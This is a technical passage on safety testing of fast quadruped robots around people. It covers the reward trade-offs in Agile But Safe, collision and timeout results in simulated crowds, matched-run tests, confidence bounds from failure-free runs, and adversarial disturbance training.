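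The search treats a commanded velocity as if the robot had already reached it. A Go1 slowing from 3.1 to 1.5 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 0.4 seconds and travels 0.9 metres. The network could therefore rate 1.5 m/s as safe at a spot that the robot will pass much faster. The value also predicts only whether the fast policy would fail, not whether the recovery policy can still save the robot, so the warning can come when there is no longer room to brake.

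### What a collision costs in the reward

The fast policy learned from a reward that subtracts 100 for every step in which the robot's body or legs are in unwanted contact. The main speed term adds 10·v/4.5 per step, where v is the forward speed in m/s and 4.5 m/s is a limit the robot cannot reach. The term adds the full 10 once the robot is at the goal.

The exchange rate between speed and contact depends on the number of steps per second, which He and colleagues do not give. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*, run a policy modelled on this one at 50 steps per second. At that rate, running 1 m/s faster for one second earns

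50 × 10 × 1/4.5 ≈ 111,

slightly more than one step of contact costs.

Over a whole run, speed can be worth more. If a robot runs D metres straight to its goal at speed v in an episode of T seconds, the speed term adds up to

111·D + 500·(T − D/v).

The first part is the same at any speed, so running faster increases the total reward by bringing the robot to the goal sooner. Over 7 metres, going from 2 to 3 m/s saves 1.17 seconds and adds about 580 to the reward, nearly enough to offset six steps of contact penalties. The actual incentive is smaller because training discounts later rewards.

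These sums are incomplete without knowing whether a collision ends a training episode, which the paper does not state. A collision could be penalised without ending the episode. The system's code builds on a training package called Legged Gym, and the *legged robot config* documentation for LeggedGym-Ex, a related package, lists penalised contacts and episode-ending contacts as separate settings.

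If the episode continues after a collision, the penalty is 100 for contact lasting one step and 500 for contact lasting a tenth of a second. If the episode ends, the robot also loses all later reward. At 50 steps per second, the terms for being at the goal with the right heading during the last two seconds add up to as much as 7,500. Discounting reduces this loss. At 0.99 per step, a common choice, a reward five seconds away counts for only 8 per cent of its undiscounted value.

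If a collision reduces total reward by C, running 1 m/s faster for one second raises expected reward as long as it increases the probability of a collision by less than 111/C. That limit is about 22 percentage points for a loss of 500 and about 2 points for a loss of 5,000. For a one-step brush that doesn't end the episode, running faster always raises expected reward. The comparison of 111 with 100 describes only this mildest case, so it isn't evidence that the robot learned to run through obstacles whenever that saved a second.

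The collision term also subtracts the same 100 per step whether the robot hits a wall or a child, at walking pace or at full speed. If the robot can no longer avoid contact, this term gives it no incentive to brake first, although braking would reduce the energy of the impact.

Waiting also reduces the reward. A robot that stops for one second instead of running at 2.4 m/s loses about 270 from the speed term. If it stands still more than 2 metres from its goal and faces more than 105 degrees away from it, another term subtracts 20 per step, so one second of this is penalized as much as ten steps of contact. This penalty makes sense among fixed obstacles, where waiting achieves nothing, but turning aside and standing still is a good way to let a person pass.

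### Collisions and timeouts in simulation

Agile But Safe tested the controllers in a simulated area of 5.5 by 4 metres containing eight obstacles, about two and a half times the highest density in training. The tests used three random seeds (repetitions with different random starting conditions) and 10,000 random episodes, each counted as a success, a collision or a timeout. The layout was much more cluttered than most pavements, so the results are useful for comparing controllers but do not predict how often the robot would hit something in a street.

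In one comparison, the team changed only the weight on the speed term and ran the fast policy without the recovery policy. Collisions increased with the weight, from 15.5 per cent of runs with it halved to 21.7 per cent with the normal weight and 26.1 per cent with it doubled. At 50 steps per second, an extra 1 m/s for one second earned a reward of about 56, 111 and 222 respectively. Even with the weight halved, when that extra second earned only about half the penalty for one step of contact, the robot hit something in almost one run in six. Some of those collisions presumably happened because the policy reacted too late or misjudged a gap, and a lower weight on speed may not prevent these.

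The table compares five controllers at the normal weight. Speeds are averages over successful runs only.

| Controller | Success | Collision | Timeout | Mean speed | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s | 3.55 m/s |
| Full system, abrupt collision score | 81.7% | 14.7% | 3.6% | 2.27 m/s | 3.45 m/s |
| Full system | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s | 3.48 m/s |
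| Constrained learning | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s | 2.45 m/s |
| Constrained learning with recovery policy | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s | 2.40 m/s |

Adding the recovery policy cut the collision rate by 16 percentage points, to well below the 15.5 per cent achieved by halving the speed reward. The success rate rose by less than 2 points, which is within the variation between seeds, while timeouts rose by 14, so the recovery policy mostly replaced collisions with runs in which the robot failed to arrive. This is a large improvement for bystanders, since a robot that stops short does not hit anyone. An operator might be less satisfied if one delivery in seven never arrived, and a robot stuck in a doorway can itself become a hazard.

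Agile But Safe describes the loss of agility as minor. Mean speed fell by only 13 per cent, but that average leaves out the timeouts, which include the runs where the robot hesitated longest. Comparing success rates alone would also have missed the main difference between the two controllers. A robot can improve any one of collision rate, timeout rate and speed while worsening the others (one that never moves has a collision rate of zero), so all three need to appear together.

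The full system's collision rate is 5.7 per cent, with a spread of 2.9 points between seeds. With this many episodes, random variation in the test runs accounts for at most about 0.4 points, so the rest must come from differences between the trained networks. The same code and reward can evidently produce controllers with noticeably different collision rates. A manufacturer that retrains its policy therefore can't rely on the collision rate of the previous version.

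The constrained-learning baseline, PPO-Lagrangian, treats collisions as a separate cost with a limit of zero and automatically increases the weight on that cost while the policy exceeds the limit. The humanoid controller of Wang, Yang and colleagues used a constraint with the same aim. Despite the limit of zero, the baseline collided in 9.1 per cent of test runs, and it was 41 per cent slower than the fast policy alone. The full system collided less often and moved faster than the baseline. Adding the value network and recovery policy to the baseline reduced collisions to 2.8 per cent, the lowest rate of all, but more than a quarter of runs timed out.

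### Tests on the physical robot

Agile But Safe then tested three of the controllers on a real Go1, ten times each on three courses: a dim and narrow corridor, a hall with furniture, and an outdoor area with few obstacles.

| Controller | Corridor collisions | Hall collisions | Outdoor collisions | Mean time, corridor / hall / outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5.06 / 3.74 / 4.15 s |
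| Full system | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.91 / 4.75 / 4.46 s |
| Constrained learning | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6.80 / 6.13 / 6.05 s |

The ranking matches the simulation, but the difference between the full system's one collision and the baseline's four could easily be chance. One collision in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The full system's collision happened in the corridor, where the network that predicts ray distances failed to detect an object in the poor light. The value network uses the same predicted distances as the fast policy, so if those distances omit an obstacle, neither can take it into account, and the recovery policy is not triggered.

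The team also showed the robot dodging a swinging leg, a moving stroller and a person walking in snow. Lindahl (2024), writing for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, reports that people jumped in front of the robot to test its reactions. These runs show that the controller can respond to people, which none of the robots in the public accidents visibly did. But they are examples without a count of failures, so they give no collision rate for people.

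Agile But Safe became less reliable in later tests when the robot carried a payload or crossed wet or slippery ground, a weakness the original courses had not revealed. Zhong and colleagues, a team that includes three of the system's designers, ran it on a Go1, which had to reach a goal and return without touching anything. The robot succeeded in seven of eight trials under normal conditions, three of eight on a wet grass slope, one of eight with a 5 kg payload, and none on a very slippery floor. With the payload, it could not make a 90-degree turn.

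The designers had shown the same controller carrying 12 kg, but staying upright under a load is easier than steering around boxes while carrying it. In training, they had varied the robot's mass by only 1.5 kg either way and friction between 0.4 and 1.1, so the value network had learned to predict failures within those ranges. A heavier robot or a slippery floor changes how quickly the robot can turn and stop, and the network receives no input that measures mass or friction.

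Zhong and colleagues added a network that estimates payload and friction from the robot's recent movements and passes the estimates to both the fast policy and the value network. Their version succeeded in 26 of the 32 trials, compared with 11 for the original. Failed trials therefore fell from 21 to 6, a factor of 3.5. The abstract reports a collision rate 2.36 times lower, but that is the ratio of the success rates. A delivery robot carries changing loads in all weathers, so a collision rate measured with no payload on a dry floor would be a poor guide to its ordinary use.

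### What the training left out

All the obstacles in training were stationary. The fast policy and the value network also receive only the current ray distances, so a person walking towards the robot produces the same input as a person standing at the same spot. The value network predicts how the robot's own motion will turn out among fixed obstacles, but it doesn't predict where a person will go. Changliu Liu, one of the designers, told Lindahl that the robot has "a very clear vision of what will happen in the future", which overstates what the network does.

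Frequent updates partly make up for this, because the robot sees the person at a new distance each time and can react again. Agile But Safe acknowledges that this works only while things move slowly, and that a collision may happen if an object moves faster than the recovery policy can. The robot can be commanded to move backwards at up to 1.5 m/s, which is just fast enough to retreat from someone walking straight at it at 1.4 m/s, but not from a jogger. Its sideways limit of 0.3 m/s is far too slow to step out of a walker's path, so it would have to turn first. Wu and colleagues retested the system in moving crowds in 2026, after retraining only its fast policy, and it collided in 44 per cent of runs in the most crowded setting.

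The narrow field of view causes a different problem, which gets worse as the robot slows down. Suppose that a robot moves straight ahead at speed v, a person crosses its path at right angles at speed w, and the two are going to meet. The person then stays at a constant angle from the robot's heading,

θ = arctan(w/v).

For a person walking at 1.4 m/s and a robot running at 3.1 m/s, the angle is 24 degrees, well inside the rays' 45-degree limit. If the robot moves at 1 m/s, the angle is 54 degrees, and the person stays outside the rays until almost the moment of contact. The same happens whenever the robot is slower than the walker. With this sensor, slowing down near people, normally a precaution, leaves those approaching from the side undetected. A test with a person or dummy crossing at several speeds would reveal this problem, but one with obstacles only in front of the robot would not.

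He and colleagues suggest adding cameras around the body. The later *Omni-Perception* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with lidar, feeding the readings directly into the learned controller so that a legged robot can avoid obstacles on all sides.

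## Testing fast quadrupeds in simulated crowds

A robot with sensors on all sides can locate the people around it, but when moving fast it also has to account for where they are going. Wu and colleagues designed a controller called VOP-Nav to do this. In July 2026 they compared it in simulated crowds with five other navigation methods, including Agile But Safe.

### Velocity obstacles

A velocity obstacle is the set of robot velocities that would lead to a collision with a particular person or object within a set time. Treat the robot A and the person B as circles with radii r_A and r_B, positions p_A and p_B, and steady velocities v_A and v_B. For a time horizon τ, the velocity obstacle is

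VO = { v_A : |(p_B − p_A) − (v_A − v_B)·t| ≤ r_A + r_B for some t between 0 and τ }.

Suppose a person is 4 metres ahead of the robot, their radii add up to 0.8 metres, and τ is 2 seconds. The remaining gap of 3.2 metres closes within those 2 seconds if the two approach each other at 1.6 m/s or more. The robot's forward speed must therefore stay below 1.6 m/s if the person stands still, below 0.6 m/s if the person walks towards it at 1 m/s, and below 2.6 m/s if the person walks away at 1 m/s.

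Each person in a crowd rules out the velocities at which a robot would hit them within τ seconds if they kept moving as before. ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), an established method that does not use learning, picks the remaining velocity closest to the one that leads towards the goal. It needs the position and velocity of every person, which sensors often cannot supply when people block the robot's view of one another. In a dense crowd, every velocity may also be ruled out.

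In VOP-Nav, one network takes five successive lidar scans and estimates the range of safe speeds in each of 360 directions, without tracking individual people. The policy that moves the legs receives these ranges as input and loses reward during training whenever the robot's speed falls outside them.

Wu and colleagues also tested the two uses of the ranges separately. In a crowded square, a policy without the ranges collided in 32.8 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 30.2 per cent with the ranges only in the reward, 28.1 per cent with them only in the input, and 15.7 per cent with them in both. With the input alone, the policy had better information about danger but no penalty for unsafe speeds, and this mostly made the robot faster. Its mean speed rose from 2.0 to 2.4 m/s.

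### Simulated people who make way

The simulated people were upright cylinders 1.7 metres tall and 1 metre across. In the training setting, they moved in straight lines at up to 1.5 m/s, bounced off the walls and ignored the robot. In the other four settings (a forest, an office, a square and a low-speed area), they steered around each other using a method related to ORCA. This could favour the methods that use velocity obstacles, because the crowd moved according to the same theory.

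A reactivity coefficient between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of these agents that also steer around the robot. It was 0.2 in the forest and the slow setting, 0.4 in the office, and 0.6 in the square, where about 12 of the 20 agents would steer around the robot and the rest would ignore it.

Wu and colleagues set the coefficient higher for denser settings because people in crowds tend to be more responsive. This is realistic, but it makes the collision rate a weaker measure of the robot's own behaviour, since a pedestrian who steps aside prevents a collision whether or not the robot reacts. They published no results for the square with the coefficient at zero, so the number of collisions that the pedestrians prevented is unknown.

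### Results in the square and the slow setting

The square measured 8 by 10 metres, and its only fixed obstacles were walls along two sides. Speeds in the table are averages over successful runs.

| Method | Success, square | Collision, square | Timeout, square | Mean speed, square | Collision, slow setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOP-Nav | 83.7% | 15.7% | 0.7% | 1.96 m/s | 6.1% |
| ORCA | 76.9% | 19.9% | 3.1% | 1.53 m/s | 2.3% |
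| NavRL | 71.8% | 20.5% | 7.7% | 1.25 m/s | 5.1% |
| HEIGHT | 3.8% | 23.7% | 72.6% | 0.44 m/s | 29.6% |
| Agile But Safe | 53.1% | 44.2% | 2.7% | 2.24 m/s | 13.8% |
| REASAN | 47.3% | 50.6% | 2.1% | 1.57 m/s | 12.4% |

NavRL combines a learned navigation policy with a safety filter that uses velocity obstacles. HEIGHT is a learned planner for crowds. NavRL, HEIGHT and ORCA received exact information about the moving obstacles from the simulator, while the other three methods used simulated sensors.

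Agile But Safe and REASAN collided about a third or a quarter as often in the slow setting as in the square. The slow setting had 12 boxes and eight people moving at 0.6 m/s in 100 square metres. The people were slower than in the square but also only about a third as densely packed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the people's speed.

Good results among stationary obstacles are poor evidence that a robot will be safe among people. In *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds*, MacLin, Peterson and colleagues (2026) sent a simulated Spot, a quadruped made by Boston Dynamics, through 50 layouts of 25 cylinders, first with the cylinders fixed and then with each one sliding from side to side at 0.5 to 1 m/s. Neither their planner nor another team's safety-filter method collided in any of the fixed layouts. When the cylinders moved, their planner collided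 in nine layouts and the safety-filter method in 27.

HEIGHT shows that low speed alone does not prevent contact. The robot's forward speed commands cannot exceed 0.5 m/s, yet it collided in 20 to 30 per cent of runs across the five settings. In one run that Wu and colleagues traced, the robot moved too slowly to avoid a fast obstacle.

HEIGHT also had four times as long to finish, so people had more time to walk into it. It spent an average of at least 43 seconds per run in the crowd, since 72.6 per cent of its runs in the square lasted the full 60 seconds. An Agile But Safe robot needs about 4 seconds to cross 9 metres at its mean speed. HEIGHT collided roughly a twentieth as often per second in the crowd, and the same robot would carry about 4 per cent as much kinetic energy at HEIGHT's mean speed as at Agile But Safe's. The collision rate per second is more informative than the rate per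 crossing for someone who spends an afternoon in a plaza with such robots. A benchmark should report both rates and the robot's speed at contact.

VOP-Nav had the highest success rate in all five settings but the lowest collision rate in only two, the forest and the square. ORCA collided least in the other three, partly because it often stopped making progress. In the slow setting it timed out in 31 per cent of runs.

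Some of those timed-out runs would have ended in a collision if they had continued. When Wu and colleagues doubled the time limit in the training setting, ORCA's success rate rose from 35.1 to 59.9 per cent, and its collision rate rose from 14.1 to 22.7 per cent. About a quarter of the runs that the extra time resolved therefore ended in a collision, which means that a short time limit can make a hesitant robot look safer than it is.

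### How far to trust the ranking

Wu and colleagues compared their own method with others in the simulator where they had trained it among moving obstacles. They adapted the other methods to that simulator and tried to optimise them, but acknowledge that differences between environments and walking controllers may have affected the results.

Agile But Safe was at a particular disadvantage because its value network did not converge in the new training setting. Wu and colleagues therefore reused the original network and recovery policy and retrained only the fast policy. The network had learned to predict the failures of a different fast policy among stationary obstacles, so its warnings may have come at the wrong times. This hybrid had a collision rate of 44.2 per cent, and a fully retrained version might do better. The failure to converge also suggests that the method does not extend easily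 to moving people.

The VOP-Nav figures in the main comparison come from one trained policy. Across eight random seeds, VOP-Nav's collision rate in the square averaged 16.6 per cent, close to that policy's 15.7 per cent. In the office, the average was 23.6 per cent, against 14.9 per cent for that policy. ORCA collided in 8.8 per cent of office runs and NavRL in 11.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute the variation to furniture and walls that block the robot's view.

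*REASAN* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did better in its designers' own tests. It uses a navigation policy to propose a velocity, a second policy to change it when an obstacle is close, and a third to move the legs. In the densest simulated mix of fixed and moving obstacles, the robot succeeded in 79.1 per cent of runs. A real Unitree Go2 had no collisions in almost 14 minutes of tests at up to 2 m/s, including runs in which a person suddenly blocked its path. But those real-world tests involved only one person, and the avoidance policy had trained with at most three moving obstacles, so a square with 20 was far outside its training conditions.

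Yuan and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the distance to obstacles from lidar, penalising it more heavily for overestimates than for underestimates. In a test where the robot had to hold its position while two to four obstacles crossed it, this raised the success rate from 27.9 to 65.8 per cent. The lidar, mounted on the robot's head, missed an obstacle 0.3 metres high. A person lying on the ground can be lower than that, so tests should include one.

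*UEREBot* (Xu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order for the two older systems in tests with fast-moving balls on rough ground. REASAN avoided every ball in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 56 per cent for Agile But Safe. The testers' own system again came first, with 81 per cent. A buyer choosing between controllers would need results from an independent tester.

### Trials with real people

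Wu and colleagues ran VOP-Nav on a Go2 without further training. Indoors, seven people walked around the test area and deliberately stepped into the robot's path, and the robot completed all 15 runs without a collision. Outdoors, with eight people on a narrow path or in a grove, it completed 12 of 15 runs, collided twice and timed out once. Two collisions in 30 runs are compatible with a true collision rate between about 1 and 22 per cent.

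Wu and colleagues attribute the outdoor failures mainly to errors in the robot's estimate of its own position and speed. Indoors, a motion-capture system had supplied these measurements, so the perfect indoor record is little evidence of how the robot would perform on a street, where no such system is available. The participants also knew they were in a test and could step aside. The robot averaged about 1.4 m/s, compared with almost 2 m/s in the simulated square. The team kept it in controlled areas because its aggressive movement might have alarmed the public.

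In a separate demonstration, the robot stopped when someone threw an obstacle into its path 1 metre ahead. With a 0.2-second delay and braking of 4 m/s², a robot can stop within that distance from speeds of up to 2.1 m/s. Wu and colleagues do not report how fast the robot was moving.

MacLin and colleagues had a similar result with a real Spot, which touched an obstacle in two of 22 crossings among five moving robots. Their planner replanned about 36 times a second but treated each obstacle as stationary between updates, which they consider the likely cause of the contacts.

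### Obstacles that approach quickly

Most simulated pedestrians walk, but real children run and real cyclists come round corners. A jogger at 3 m/s and a robot at 2 m/s meeting head-on approach each other at 5 m/s. REASAN's distance estimates extend only to 3 metres, which leaves 0.6 seconds before impact.

*REBot* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) measured how success at avoiding an approaching object depends on the time available. Its controller, also for the Go2, makes the robot crouch or jump away, and a recovery policy then steadies it. The simulated robot started from a standstill.

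| Time available | REBot avoided | Agile But Safe avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 s | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 s | 65% | 11% |
| 1.5 to 4.0 s | 81% | 51% |

With less than half a second to react, almost nothing worked, so a robot in a busy place has to detect people early or move slowly enough to gain time. On the real robot, REBot avoided 56 per cent of pokes, thrown balls and kicks, with motion capture tracking both the robot and the obstacles. A robot that relied on its own sensors would probably have done worse. A running robot would also have to overcome its momentum, and these tests did not measure that effect.

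The evasive movement can itself be dangerous. REBot moved an average of 0.47 metres when it had 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to react, and it tends to jump backwards because of the shape of its legs. A robot that jumps back to avoid a ball could hit someone standing close behind it.

UEREBot, the later system from the same group, adds navigation towards a goal and a safety filter that checks the evasive command against fixed obstacles and predicted movements. Removing the filter reduced the share of simulated runs that reached the goal without hitting a fixed obstacle from 80 to 74 per cent. In 200 real trials with thrown balls, stick pokes and people approaching quickly, the full system avoided the moving obstacles 70 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues do not give a separate figure for people. A test of evasive movement should place a second dummy behind or beside the robot and count contact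 with either one.

### Matched runs with and without a person

A tester can measure directly whether a robot responds to people by running the same scenario twice, once with a person and once without, and comparing the robot's motion. The collision rate doesn't measure this, because a robot that ignores people will miss many of them by luck or because they move out of the way, and a responsive robot may still hit someone who appears too late to avoid.

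Software engineers use a similar method, metamorphic testing, when they cannot define the correct output but know how it should change with the input. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, illustrate it with a program that calculates sin(x), which should give the same answer for x and x + 2π even if the tester does not know the answer. They also change driving scenes, for example by adding a pedestrian. For a legged robot, the rule would be that it should slow down or change course when a person is added to its path.

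The tester first runs the simulation without a person, using a fixed random seed so that sensor noise, friction and other random choices can be repeated. This run shows where the robot will be at each moment. The tester then repeats the run with the same seed, adding a simulated person who moves to a point on the robot's path, timed so that the robot will hit them unless it changes its motion. The person should not make way (a reactivity coefficient of zero).

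Three comparisons then describe the response, using only the time before any contact:

- the difference in speed at each moment;
- the distance between the two paths, averaged over time;
- the time from when the person becomes visible until the two runs first differ.

For the second comparison, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, provide a measure. They removed one agent at a time from simulated crowds and calculated

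E = (1/n) · Σ |p₁(t) − p₀(t)|,

where p₁ and p₀ are the positions with and without that agent, and n is the number of time steps. They also found that an agent can have an indirect effect. An elderly pedestrian may cause another walker to change course, and the robot may respond only to that walker. The first matched runs should therefore contain one person and no crowd.

Small differences between runs can appear even when the robot has not responded to the person. Adding an object may change the order in which the simulator draws random numbers, and physics calculations on graphics cards may not repeat exactly. A third run, with the person behind a wall where they cannot affect the robot, measures this background variation. Only larger differences count as a response. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir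 and colleagues, 2026) used a comparable control for edits to the written reasoning of driving models, subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording from the effect of a change in meaning.

In a hypothetical test, a robot is running straight ahead at 3 m/s when a person steps out and stops 3 metres in front of it. Without braking, the robot would reach the person in one second. Three controllers all brake at 4 m/s² once they respond.

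| Controller | First response | Mean distance between paths over that second | Speed on reaching the person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 cm | 3.0 m/s | Collision |
| B | 0.8 s | 0.5 cm | 2.0 m/s | Collision |
| C | 0.3 s | 23 cm | | Stops 1 m short |

Braking from 3 m/s takes 1.1 metres, so the robot has to respond within about 0.6 seconds. Controllers A and B have the same collision rate but need different repairs. A may lack a working sensor or an incentive to avoid people, whereas B needs to respond sooner or run more slowly. If the person stands just beside the robot's path, A passes at full speed without touching them, and an ordinary test records a success. The matched runs are still identical, which shows that the robot took no account of the person.

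*MarMot* (2023) notes that satisfying the expected relation in a metamorphic test does not guarantee correct behaviour. The robot might respond by slowing down too little or swerving into somebody else, so the tester still needs the collision rate and the closest distance to each person. Some collisions are unavoidable. Every planner collided in five of the 50 moving layouts tested by MacLin and colleagues, possibly because no collision-free path existed. The stopping-distance formula can identify many such cases in advance.

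Runs can be matched exactly only in simulation, because real people cannot repeat their movements precisely. With a physical robot, a team could move a dummy along a rail, do repeated runs with and without the dummy, and compare the averages. Volunteers can also follow a script. *RESONATE* (2026), a set of navigation tests for service robots, includes a "curious person" who follows the robot's movements and keeps blocking its path from about 50 centimetres away.

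## Finding rare failures by random sampling and by adversarial search

Matched runs show whether a robot responded to a person in one scenario, but a tester still has to choose which scenarios to run and how many. The tester can draw scenarios at random and count the failures, or train a second network, an adversary, to find scenarios in which the robot fails. Researchers have tried both methods on legged robots, but nearly always to look for falls, so both need changes before they can show whether a robot will hit someone.

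### How many failure-free runs are enough

Suppose that a robot fails in a fraction p of the scenarios it will meet, and that each test run is an independent random draw from those scenarios. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is ε or more, that chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A tester who accepts a probability of at most β of passing such a robot therefore needs

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β, which gives n ≥ ln(β)/ln(1 − ε).

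The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − ε) is negative. Confidence of 95 per cent means β = 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs, while showing it with much higher confidence takes little more than twice as many. At one run every two minutes, 299 runs take about 10 hours and 2,995 take about 100 hours.

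The formula can also be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 3/n as a rough value for this limit. The exact values are 13.9 per cent after 20 runs and 5.8 per cent after 50. By the same calculation, VOP-Nav's 15 collision-free indoor runs among real people rule out only collision rates above 18 per cent.

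A single failure raises the number of runs needed to rule out a 1 per cent rate from 299 to 473. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is the exact calculation for any number of failures. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, because a tester who continues until 299 clean runs occur in a row will eventually pass almost any robot.

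A policy that passes a test may still hit people too often. If each test run represents one encounter with a pedestrian, a delivery robot that meets 500 people a day could have a collision rate just under 1 per cent and hit almost five of them daily. At just under 0.1 per cent, it would still hit someone about every two days.

### Mapping where a robot stays upright

An operator can't tell from a failure rate which conditions are dangerous. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) tried to find the set of states from which a legged robot rarely fails. In their simplest test, a state consists of the robot's current walking speed and the speed it has just been commanded to reach. For this test, they divided the possible states into a grid with points 0.2 m/s apart. A set of states is "almost safe" if at most a fraction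 ε of runs starting from its grid points end in a failure.

The procedure starts with a set that is probably too large and corrects it as the results come in:

1. Pick a grid point in the set at random and run the robot from there for up to ten seconds.
2. If the robot falls, remove the states it passed through, along with any states that earlier runs had linked to them. Start the next runs near the removed states, where other failures are likely.
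3. If the robot stays upright but reaches a state outside the set, add that state.
4. After any failure or change to the set, restart the count of clean runs. Stop when the count reaches ln(β)/ln(1 − ε).

Weng and colleagues applied this to six combinations of robot and controller in the simulator MuJoCo. The robots were Rabbit, a two-legged machine that moves only in a vertical plane, the biped Cassie and the humanoid Digit. Four of the six controllers used reinforcement learning and the other two relied on hand-built models of walking. For one Digit controller, the procedure took an average of 619 runs, of which 116 ended in a fall or failed to start properly. The final clean sequence accounted for 342, the number needed for ε = 2 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. (Parts of the text give ε as 5 per cent, which would need only 135.)

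Rabbit could speed up safely to 1.5 m/s but fell easily when commanded to slow abruptly from that speed to 0.2 m/s. With one of its learned controllers, Cassie had a high risk of falling when it sped up or slowed down abruptly. If a navigation layer detected a pedestrian and commanded either robot to stop, the robot could fall, perhaps onto the pedestrian.

Another Cassie controller fell when its speed command switched between fast and slow at a medium frequency. At low frequencies it followed the changes, and at high frequencies it kept roughly the same speed. A navigation layer might produce this kind of input if a person lingered at the edge of the robot's path and the software alternated between stopping and going. Weng and colleagues mention that the manufacturer's controller for Digit had a similar problem when an operator moved the joystick back and forth, and that a firmware update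 apparently fixed it.

The safe sets also had irregular shapes. Under repeated pushes, one robot survived at least 100 trials each when walking backwards at 0.2 m/s, stepping on the spot and walking forwards at 0.4 m/s, but fell in two of five trials when walking forwards at 0.2 m/s. A tester who checked only the slowest and fastest speeds could have wrongly assumed that those in between were safe.

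### What the guarantee covers

A robot that passes at ε = 2 per cent may still fall in one run out of 50. If every ten seconds on a street were as demanding as a test run, that would allow about seven falls an hour. The guarantee also applies only to the grid points. Extending it to other states assumes that nearby states behave alike, and the irregular results above are a reason to doubt that.

The stated confidence of 99.9 per cent is probably too high as well, because the formula assumes one fixed set, but the procedure changes the set after each failure and tries again. With more than 100 attempts, each with up to a 0.1 per cent chance of passing an unsafe set, the total chance of error could in theory exceed 10 per cent. The real chance is probably much lower, since a set with a 10 per cent failure rate would almost never complete 342 runs without a failure. A tester could remove the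 problem by running a fresh batch once the set is final.

The most serious limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution of scenarios the tester sampled from. Suppose a child steps out in one of every 200 scenarios, and the robot hits the child every time but never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent, and there is a 22 per cent chance that no child steps out in 299 runs and the robot completes them all without a failure. To rule out a 1 per cent collision rate for children who step out, the tester needs 299 collision-free runs in which a child does so.

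Nobody knows the right distribution for how people behave around legged robots, and the choice affects the results. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three navigation strategies in 7,488 simulated runs. Changing only how hurried the simulated pedestrians were reversed 8.6 per cent of the rankings by robot travel time and 22.4 per cent of the rankings by average pedestrian delay. *Stranger Danger!* (2024) made the movements of simulated pedestrians increasingly noisy. The performance of ORCA and a learned planner fell most, because both implicitly rely on people moving as the ORCA model predicts.

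The bound also applies only to the version of the policy that the tester ran, and only if the runs are independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. If a motor warms up over 50 consecutive runs on one afternoon, those runs provide less information than 50 independent ones, and little evidence of how the robot will walk on a cold morning.

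### Training a network to make the robot fall

Random sampling can easily miss a failure that requires several events in a particular order. If a robot falls only after one specific sequence of ten pushes, each from one of four directions, random pushes will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, therefore used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to find such sequences for the quadruped ANYmal.

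The adversary receives the same inputs as the walking policy and can interfere with the robot in three ways. It can change the speed command, add errors to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, or apply forces to its body or feet. At each step it earns

r = −1 + 0.1·g + 0.05·(ω_x² + ω_y²) + 5·Σ max(0, |τ_j|/τ_lim,j − 1).

The −1 applies until the robot fails, so the adversary gains by causing a failure quickly. The variable g rises from −1 when the robot is upright to 1 when it has rolled over, ω_x and ω_y measure how fast the body is rocking, and the last term rewards motor torques above their limits. These smaller rewards guide the adversary before it has caused its first fall.

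Shi and colleagues tried to keep the disturbances realistic. Against their stronger policy, they limited speed commands to 0.5 m/s in any direction, orientation errors to 3 degrees and forces on the feet to 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5 kg object. No disturbance could change by more than a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. They also penalised large weights in the adversary's network, because otherwise the adversary learned to switch between extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do.

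The first target was a simple blind policy controlling a robot walking at 0.4 m/s. Four standard push tests, using random or maximum forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis, did not make the robot fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary, limited to the same forces, made it fall every time. These results can both be correct because, by the sampling formula, 1,000 trials without a fall only put the failure rate under random pushes below about 0.3 per cent. There could still be a rare sequence of pushes that always makes the robot fall.

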